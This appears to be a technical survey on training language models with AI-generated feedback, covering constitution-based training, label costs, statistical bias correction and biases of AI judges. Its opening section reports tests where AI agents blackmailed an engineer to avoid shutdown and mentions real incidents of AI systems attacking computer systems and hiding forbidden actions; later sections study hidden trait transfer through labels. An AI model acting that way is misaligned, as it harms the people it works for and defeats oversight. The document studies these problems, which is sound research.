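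Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic trains Claude on generated documents about the constitution, then on example conversations that follow it, and then by reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks. The constitution therefore shapes Claude's training data before any reward model scores its answers.

### What carries over to new situations

No constitution can cover every case, so its value depends on how the model behaves in situations outside its training. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests. The researchers trained copies of it on different data.

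| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result from training on similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in the advice conversations never has to act. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in the prompt. Training on the unrevised drafts left misbehaviour at 19%, almost as high as with no training.

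Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests lowered misbehaviour on those tests but not on separate automated audits, so a developer who relied on the tests would overestimate the model's safety. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score on an older version of the audit.

The researchers used the reward model from Claude's RLHF training to select good examples of the AI facing a dilemma. This worked even worse than having a judge model remove the examples in which the AI misbehaved. They think the reward model was poor at scoring behaviour in these situations because most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat. AI labels and a good constitution don't prevent this weakness if all the comparisons come from one kind of task.

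In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and invented stories about AIs behaving well, none of them written to resemble the tests. Together, the documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Documents taught the constitution's content better than question-and-answer conversations containing the same information. Similarly, Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that teaching a model its written specification before alignment training improved how that training generalised.

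These results all come from one company's models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the methods would stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product, so a model can learn what the constitution says without adopting it.

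Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

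The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found some training data whose effects carried over to a few unfamiliar tests, after trying other data whose effects did not, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. A developer shouldn't assume that a constitution has worked just because the model can explain it or behaves well in chat. The best available check is to test the model in situations unlike anything in its training data, and these tests remain useful only as long as nobody trains on them.

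## Using a general-purpose model as the labeller

Constitutional AI still relied on people for its helpfulness labels, and its harmlessness test gave people and models different instructions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023). They had a general-purpose model relabel pairs that people had already labelled, then trained one policy on each set of labels.

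### From a prompt to a soft label

The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, which Google had trained to follow instructions but not to judge responses. Its prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with two candidate responses, and a closing line such as "Preferred Summary=". As in Constitutional AI, the soft label comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers, here "1" and "2". To include reasoning, the developer first prompts the model to explain which response is better, then adds that explanation to the prompt and calls the model again to get the probabilities.

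Models often favour a response because of its position, so the software runs the labeller twice on each pair, swapping the order, and averages the results. Suppose the labeller gives a response a 0.7 probability of being the better one in one order and 0.5 in the other. The response's soft label is 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two reward scores. If the labeller instead gave 0.9 to whichever response came first, the average would be 0.5, favouring neither response. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so for 56%.

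The labeller matched 78.0% of human choices between summaries when given detailed instructions and used with reasoning, compared with 76.1% when asked a plain question. People had agreed with each other on 73–77% of such pairs, but the labeller had an easier task because its test included only pairs on which the human rater was confident. Its highest agreement with human choices was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness.

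Averaging over several sampled explanations lowered agreement in these tests, to 72.8% at the most random sampling setting, although it might be expected to correct overconfident reasoning. Using 16 explanations was no better or worse than using four, so the poorer quality of randomly sampled explanations is a more likely cause of the drop than their number.

### How people judged the policies

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy, starting from the same fine-tuned version of the smallest PaLM 2 model. People compared each policy's outputs with those of the fine-tuned model.

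| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Responses rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, and people were evenly split when they compared the two policies directly. The advantage on harmlessness was significant, but raters judged only whether each response was harmless, so a policy could score well by refusing everything.

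The reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted 74.2% of held-out human choices between summaries, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, but the policies trained with them were equally good. Labels from the plain question gave a more accurate reward model (77.9%) than labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning, but people preferred the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time. A developer choosing between labelling prompts should therefore train a small policy on each prompt's labels if possible.

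These results come from 2023 models and fairly simple tasks, and later work is less encouraging about predicting individual taste. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested whether a model that had seen some of a buyer's choices between product descriptions could predict the rest. Its predictions were 61.6% accurate and beat guessing for 79.2% of buyers, but the researchers judged it too inaccurate to replace human evaluation.

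### Scoring responses without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried direct scoring, which skips the reward model. The labeller rates each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The software averages the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each one, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1. If the labeller gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the average is 7.1, or about 0.36 after rescaling.

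With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the labeller, people preferred summaries from direct scoring to the starting model's 74% of the time. The figure was 68% for a policy trained through a reward model with a labeller of the same size. When people compared the two policies' summaries, they chose those from direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

One possible reason is that the labeller's judgements don't pass through a second model. Direct scoring also doesn't depend on a fixed set of old responses, although the policy can still learn to exploit the labeller's mistakes. However, direct scoring takes more computation. An ordinary labeller judges each training pair once, while a direct scorer has to read every rollout, and a run like Beam's has over 100 million.

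Later systems give the direct scorer more specific criteria. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the policy grades its own responses against rubrics. Rubrics written by experts made training significantly more effective. DeepSeek-V4 uses a similar design.

### Whether the gain comes from a stronger labeller

Many open models first learn to imitate answers from one model, then train on preference labels from a stronger one. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the preference stage mostly made up for weak example answers in the first stage.

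One study fine-tuned several open models on answers from GPT-3.5, then applied DPO to preferences from GPT-4. The DPO stage often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning the same models on GPT-4's answers, with no preference stage, did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

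Sharma and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose the stronger model's answers to a prompt rank around the 80th percentile of possible answers, and the policy's rank around the 40th. Preferences between the policy's answers can move it towards the best of them. They can't reinforce good answers that it never generates, but imitating the stronger model trains the policy on those answers directly.

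The model that labelled the preferences also judged the fine-tuned models. This should have favoured training on its preferences, so the success of imitation is more striking. However, a GPT-4 judge may also favour text that resembles its own, and no people checked the results.

Other evidence weakens the objection. Lee and colleagues' 68% result used a labeller the same size as the policy, but this is only a partial answer because the starting policy had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, which people rate fairly poorly. Their helpfulness experiment is a stronger test. The direct scorer and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also found that preference training can work even when the chosen response is weak, because the policy learns from the difference between the two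 responses.

A model may not keep improving when it is trained on its own labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), researchers trained a model on tasks with checkable answers, using the majority vote among its own attempts as the label. Performance improved at first, then fell rapidly. The labels had been getting less accurate before the fall, and training reinforced the errors. Hiding the wrong labels stabilised training.

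Sharma and colleagues' objection is therefore most relevant to developers who can fine-tune on a stronger model's answers. They should do that first, then check whether preference training adds anything. A developer whose policy is already among the strongest has no better model to imitate.

### The cost of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI figure covers two calls to GPT-4 at 2023 prices, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. The human figure is for reading 304 words at Google Cloud's rate at the time, about $0.11 per 50 words. It excludes the cost of training the raters and the higher fees of experts.

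Prices have changed since then, but the calculation is easy to repeat:

cost per label = 2 × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same label costs about half a cent. If the labeller writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 61, it costs about 4 cents, which is still about a fifteenth of the 2023 human price. The length of the reasoning can therefore affect the cost more than the price per token does.

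A modest number of human labels still costs little in total. At $0.67 each, 1,000 human labels cost $670, while 100,000 AI labels at 4 cents each cost about $4,000, so few projects that can afford the AI labels have a good financial reason to skip the human ones.

### Why more AI labels don't remove a bias

Suppose people prefer a new style of answer to an old one 73% of the time, and a developer estimates this figure from 1,000 human labels. The standard error, or typical sampling error, is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,000), which is 1.4 percentage points.

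Now suppose an AI labeller picks the new style 5 percentage points too often. With 100,000 labels, the sampling error is only 0.1 points, but the estimate settles at 78% instead of 73%. Another million labels would reduce the sampling error further but leave the bias unchanged. About 80 human labels have a typical error of 5 points, so in this example they are about as accurate as an unlimited number of AI labels. A reward model trained on the AI labels would learn a reward gap of 1.27 between the two styles instead of 0.99, and the policy would then train against that larger gap.

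Pooling the labels barely helps, lowering the estimate from 78% to 77.95%, because human labels make up only 1% of the total. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from pooling for summarization. A policy trained on both kinds of label beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

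A better method is to have the AI labeller judge the human-labelled pairs too, measure its error there, and subtract that error from the large set. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula for this approach, called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = λ × (AI average on the large set) + (human average − λ × AI average on the small set).

The result is unbiased for any fixed λ if both sets are random samples of the same kind of pair. A well-chosen λ also makes it at least as precise as using the human labels alone.

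The gain in precision depends on how well the AI and human labels agree. Suppose the AI labeller matches 75% of human labels in the example. On 15% of pairs it picks the new style when the person picked the old one, and on 10% it does the reverse.

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100,000 AI labels | 5.0 |
| Both sets pooled | 5.0 |
| 1,000 human labels | 1.4 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 1.6 |
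| Corrected, λ = 0.35 | 1.3 |

Subtracting the full error removes the bias, but the result is noisier than using the human labels alone. The best λ improves slightly on the human labels, by about as much as adding 120 more would. The correction therefore protects well against bias, but it replaces few human labels unless the labeller agrees with people much more often.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. They compute the loss on the AI-labelled pairs, then subtract the average difference between the loss with AI labels and the loss with human labels on the human-labelled pairs. If a different model wrote the human-labelled responses, each human-labelled pair also needs a weight. For example, a pair gets a weight of 4 if each of its two responses is twice as likely under the model that wrote the AI-labelled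 responses as under the model that wrote the pair. These weights can become extreme for long responses, so it is safer to collect human labels on responses from the model that wrote the AI-labelled set.

Xia and colleagues report that their methods beat simple pooling on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, and performed nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels. Some of those tests used a model's judgements in place of human ones.

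With very few human labels, removing all the bias can do more harm than good. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that the error of any unbiased correction of this type has a minimum set by the number of human labels, however many AI labels there are. The only exception is when the two kinds of label push training in perfectly matched directions. Their method therefore leaves some bias in place. The best share to remove is

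B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variation in human labels that the AI labels can't predict.

In the example, S is about 0.176. With 1,000 human labels, the formula removes 93% of the bias. With 50, it removes 42% and the typical error is 3.8 points, compared with 5.9 for the best unbiased correction and 5.0 for the AI labels alone. These figures assume that the developer knows the size of the bias, which is hard to estimate from 50 labels. Frankel and colleagues estimate it during training. Using models of up to 3 billion parameters, they report better results than earlier corrections when human labels were scarce.

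### Sending the hard pairs to people

Developers can also use human labels to replace the AI labels that are most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to label every pair, trains a reward model on those labels, and sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.

Suppose the labeller chose response A, but the reward model scores A at 0.3 and B at 1.5. The label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, so it may be a mistake. The system reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model's scores, sends the next group to people, and keeps the labels that agree most strongly. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected data and repeats the process.

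On two public datasets, this process matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. Policies trained on the resulting labels outperformed those trained on the full set of human labels, perhaps because the process also removes inconsistent labels.

This method finds inconsistent mistakes better than consistent ones. If the labeller always favours longer answers, the reward model learns to do the same and agrees with the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the pairs with strong agreement, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. For 100,000 pairs, that is under 100 checks, too few to detect a 5-point bias reliably. The pairs sent to people are also unusually difficult, so a developer can't use them to estimate the labeller's overall error without reweighting them. A separate random sample avoids this problem.

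### Human checks at the scale of millions

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and AI labels on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set carefully. They used search engines and AI assistants but made the final decisions themselves. For each new pair, the system found similar human-checked pairs and added them to the AI labellers' prompt as examples. Several models then voted on the label.

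The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. The system retrieved eight similar pairs for each wrong prediction and three for a correct one made with 70% confidence. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the system processed the rest without people. It kept labels that matched the reward model's predictions and sent the others back to the AI labellers.

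The researchers tested the parts of this process separately in the first round, measuring the average score on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering by AI labellers alone added 0.1 points to the starting reward model's score, while human checking added 2.3. Showing the AI labellers similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI labelling without them. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the score.

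The quality of the human work mattered too. In another test, human labels improved the score by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, AI assistants and written guidance for each pair. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore get more from fewer, better-supported human judgements. These are benchmark gains from a single round, and the AI labellers were models from 2025 or earlier, so a stronger labeller might narrow the difference.

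Other recent open recipes also use some human input, such as annotations for training DeepSeek-V4's grader. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compares pairs of its own responses using a short list of rubrics, so people can influence the reward by writing the criteria instead of labelling each pair.

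## Errors that AI labellers pass on, and how to find them

A small sample of human labels can show that an AI labeller's verdicts are off by 5 points, but not why, and different causes need different tests. A developer can find some errors by changing one detail of a pair, such as the order of the responses, and others by comparing labellers that are related to the policy with ones that aren't. A few errors may appear only in the trained policy. If every available model makes the same mistake, only outside evidence such as human judgement will expose it.

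### Order of presentation

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 AI judges pairs of chatbot responses in both orders. A judge unaffected by order would pick the first response half the time. The difference from 50% ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models weren't always better; GPT-5.4, for example, was off by 8.3 points. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9%, rising to 17% on a harder benchmark. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so these figures may not apply to judges that reason before giving a verdict.

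Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, because it favoured the same position every time.

Showing the judge each pair in both orders cancels its position bias but doesn't recover the lost information. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) found that order decided the verdict on a median of 40% of items across 27 sets of comparisons by older models. Suppose a judge decides 60% of pairs on content, choosing concrete answers over vague ones 80% of the time, and picks the first response in the other 40%. With both orders, concrete answers win 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then 0.75, instead of the 1.39 it would be if the judge decided every pair on content. If the concrete answer always came first, it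 would win 88% of the time and the gap would be 1.99.

Human raters need the same test, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, before a developer treats their choices as the standard.

### Length and confident style

The evidence on whether response length biases AI judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every one, far lower than studies of 2023 models had suggested. But they used a single judging prompt, and the responses in each pair differed in content as well as length.

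*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a bias towards padding from a preference for useful length by adding filler to some responses and cutting others short. Most of its five judges leaned towards longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. All five preferred a complete response to a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle images as well as text were more vulnerable to wordiness than to order. Developers should therefore measure length bias for each judge and task.

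Bias toward a confident style is harder to quantify. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists a preference for assertive answers, even wrong ones, as a fault of both models and people. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes the size of this bias only as "variable". Developers can test a judge for it by removing the hedges from a wrong answer and checking whether the verdict changes, as *HARVE* did with reward models.

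People also like longer answers, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries. A judge that agrees with people about long or confident answers may therefore be repeating a human bias. Developers can expose this bias by testing the judge on edited pairs, because they know which response is better, but not by comparing its labels with human labels.

### Familiar text and a judge's own text

AI judges seem to favour text written by language models more than people do. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) asked models to choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films, and compared their choices with those people made blind. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, five models each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77–95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Judges may favour model-written text because it is more familiar to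 them. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

The same five models had written the descriptions, so Żatuchin could also check whether each one favoured its own. After adjusting for how much all the judges liked each writer's text, the models favoured their own descriptions by an average of 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. In this setting, the models shared a preference for model-written text but showed no clear preference for their own.

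Self-preference is clearer when a judge marks its own mistakes. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges predict whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass if the program was its own as if it was an unrelated model's. Such mistakes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were right. For most of the other judges, the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points relative to a majority vote of judges. Explicit criteria therefore don't prevent self-preference, though it was milder with rubrics than when judges compared two responses directly.

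A model that misunderstood a problem while answering it may misunderstand it again while judging. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one. They counted only the judge's extra preference for its own answer as bias. On average, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

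Some bias remained, particularly in larger models. On open-ended prompts, the smallest Qwen 2.5 judge chose inferior answers just as often when they were another model's as when they were its own (49.8% of the time). The 32-billion-parameter judge chose its own inferior answers only 22.3% of the time, but that was 11.9 percentage points higher than its rate for other models' inferior answers. A larger judge can be more accurate overall and still favour its own answers more than a smaller one does.

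*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of this under their stricter control.

### Preference leakage between related models

A judge can also favour a policy trained on the judge's own text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

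The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. Suppose the student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, so the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The Gemini student wins 60% when Gemini judges and 40% when GPT-4o judges, so its excess is also 20%, and the score for the pair is 20%.

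With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o-Gemini pair and 16.4% for Llama-Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o-Llama. A larger Qwen student showed the same pattern. Both high scores involve Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may simply have similar preferences.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers then varied how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

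| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant version | 2.8% |

When the large models only labelled preferences for DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. Labels therefore seem to pass on less of a judge's style than example answers do. But a developer who uses the same model to label the data and evaluate the policy will still overestimate the improvement.

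The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' text, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up detectable patterns. In a later test, having another model rewrite the responses in a different style reduced the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Developers could run a similar test by comparing the policy's win rate under a related judge and an unrelated one, before and after rewriting. The gap between the two win rates doesn't show which judge is right, so developers still need some human judgements.

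### Traits hidden in preference labels

An AI labeller might also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a student and a judge. The student received ordinary instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's instructions said it loved a particular animal.

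The researchers scored each sequence by taking the log-probability that the judge assigned to it under these instructions and subtracting the log-probability under neutral instructions. For example, a sequence with log-probabilities of −40.0 under the cat instructions and −40.6 under the neutral ones would score 0.6, while one with −38.0 and −37.7 would score −0.3. The first scores higher, even though the second is more likely under both sets of instructions. For each prompt, the highest-scoring sequence became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

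They trained one copy of the student by DPO on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Both copies trained on the same numbers, so any difference between them had to come from the labels. A third copy, the control, learned from labels made without an animal. They then asked each copy for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the first model in each comparison gave the target animal a higher probability than the second did. If the labels had no effect, the figures would be around 50%.

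| Animal | Normal labels against control | Swapped labels against control | Normal against swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% | 52% |

The labels clearly passed on the preference for cats and lions but not for pandas. A second round of DPO weakened the overall effect for all three animals, but a second round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen sequences strengthened it.

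This labelling method is unusual because it subtracts the neutral score, leaving only the effect of the animal instructions. Most labellers state which response they prefer. When the researchers used the judge's stated preferences as labels, the normal policy beat the swapped one on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. They call this a failure to transmit the preference, but 0% means the policy with swapped labels favoured cats more on every question. A judge fine-tuned to prefer the animal did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. The experiment shows that labels can carry a hidden trait, but not that ordinary AI labels often do.

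### Traits hidden in reinforcement learning scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had two student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge built from the same model as the student, but instructed or fine-tuned to favour one animal, scored each list by its log-probability. The students then trained with GRPO, using the judge's full score as the reward without subtracting a neutral score.

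The researchers paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal. They compared how much the two runs changed the student's relative probability of naming each animal. They planned 48 settings but dropped two because the student too rarely followed the format. The student moved towards its judge's favoured animal in 17 of the remaining 46 settings, at a 5% false-discovery rate, and one more setting narrowly missed this threshold.

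The effects were small. In those 17 settings, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed by about 2–18% between the twin runs. The researchers sampled written answers in 12 settings and saw a change in two, which could be chance given the number of tests.

They also checked the cause in two settings by giving both twins the average of the two judges' scores. The policies changed as much as before, but the difference in animal preference disappeared.

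Kim and Choi couldn't establish any transfer in the other 28 settings. In two of these, the student appeared to move against its judge's preference, but the evidence was weak. They explain that for transfer to happen, the judge's preference has to affect which number lists score higher, and reinforcing those lists has to make the student more likely to name the same animal. In one of the two settings, the judge favoured elephants, but the lists it scored higher tended to push the student towards tigers. This apparent reversal didn't persist under two other wordings of the judge's instructions.

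No transfer met the threshold when the judge came from the other model family. Nor did any in 16 tests with larger judges, including some from the student's own family. This fits the theory in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) that hidden learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Using a labeller from another family is therefore a sensible precaution against hidden transfer as well as preference leakage, though the evidence comes from very small models.

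Kim and Choi then tested traits that matter more in a product, using judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student had shifted in six of the 12 settings, towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two. The choices implied by the student's probabilities changed by at most about one percentage point. Measurements taken before training correctly predicted which three settings would show no transfer and the direction in which the student would first shift in the other nine.

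### Mistakes that the labeller and policy share

A judge from another family may still make the same factual mistakes as the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that it weakens panels of judges.

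Suppose an AI judge would also get half of the questions the policy failed wrong, and would give the same wrong answer as the policy on 60% of those. It then marks 30% of the policy's wrong answers as correct, and training makes those answers more likely. Methods that keep only the labels on which several models agree will keep these errors too.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes when grading. They compared three language models with Jev, a model that gives probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. On Jev's most confident mistakes, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, versus an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. On criteria with several levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Some of that may come from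 noisy labels or from grading conventions that the human raters followed but that weren't in the rubrics.

Adding judges helps less when they make the same errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when their errors are identical. Judges built on the same base model may also share values inherited from it, which a majority vote would not correct.

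If no person reads the data, the developer also loses the chance to notice problems that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery. The developer loses disagreements between human labellers too, which can show that a criterion is vague or a question is divisive. These losses are hard to measure because a developer can't count the problems that nobody noticed.

### What AI labellers make easier

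Explicit criteria make an AI labeller easier to inspect than a group of people with private standards. A developer can read the rubric, change one line and relabel the same pairs. Human raters may be tired or remember the first attempt, and they don't always repeat their own choices. The AI judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency had an average test–retest reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench, the main set of chatbot responses in their study.

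Repeatability also makes biases easier to measure. A developer can cheaply have a model label thousands of pairs in both orders, and can correct a stable bias once its size is known. This is a good reason to use AI labels, provided that someone checks them for bias. GPT-5's self-preference and Qwen 3 8B's order bias show that labels can be wrong even when the rubric is precise and the answers are consistent.

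### A procedure for checking an AI labeller

1. **Swap the order.** Run at least several hundred pairs both ways, including difficult ones. Record how often the judge picks the first response and how often its verdict changes. A judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others can look unbiased on average.

2. **Match the length.** Compare responses of similar length, then add filler to some and remove useful content from others. Count how often the judge picks the longer response, whichever position it is in. Make similar edits to confidence and style.

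3. **Use judges from several model families.** At least one should be unrelated to the policy, the labeller and the model that wrote the training answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family for evaluation, but warns that models with overlapping training text may still share biases. To test for self-preference, replace the judge's own wrong answers with equally wrong ones from another model.

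4. **Collect a blind human sample.** Choose pairs at random and hide who or what wrote each response. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters had little preference between human and AI text without labels, but preferred whichever text had a "human" label, even when the labels were false. Include pairs on which all the judges agree, since that is where shared mistakes remain. If the judges are unanimously wrong on 5% of such pairs, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. For factual questions, give people sources or checkable answers, because they may share the models' misconceptions.

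Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, alongside the raw agreement rate. Their judges had a raw agreement rate of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78. The raw rate excludes ties, which may explain much of the remaining gap. Developers should calculate both figures on the same pairs.

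5. **Test the trained policy on unrelated traits.** Ask about preferences, manners and values that the training data never mentions, and measure the probabilities of different answers as well as the answers themselves. Compare the policy with one trained from the same starting point using a different labeller. A before-and-after test of one policy isn't enough, because in Kim and Choi's experiments the changes common to both twins varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the difference between them. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds. It can detect only the traits that the developer thinks to test, so people should also read some of the policy's ordinary responses.
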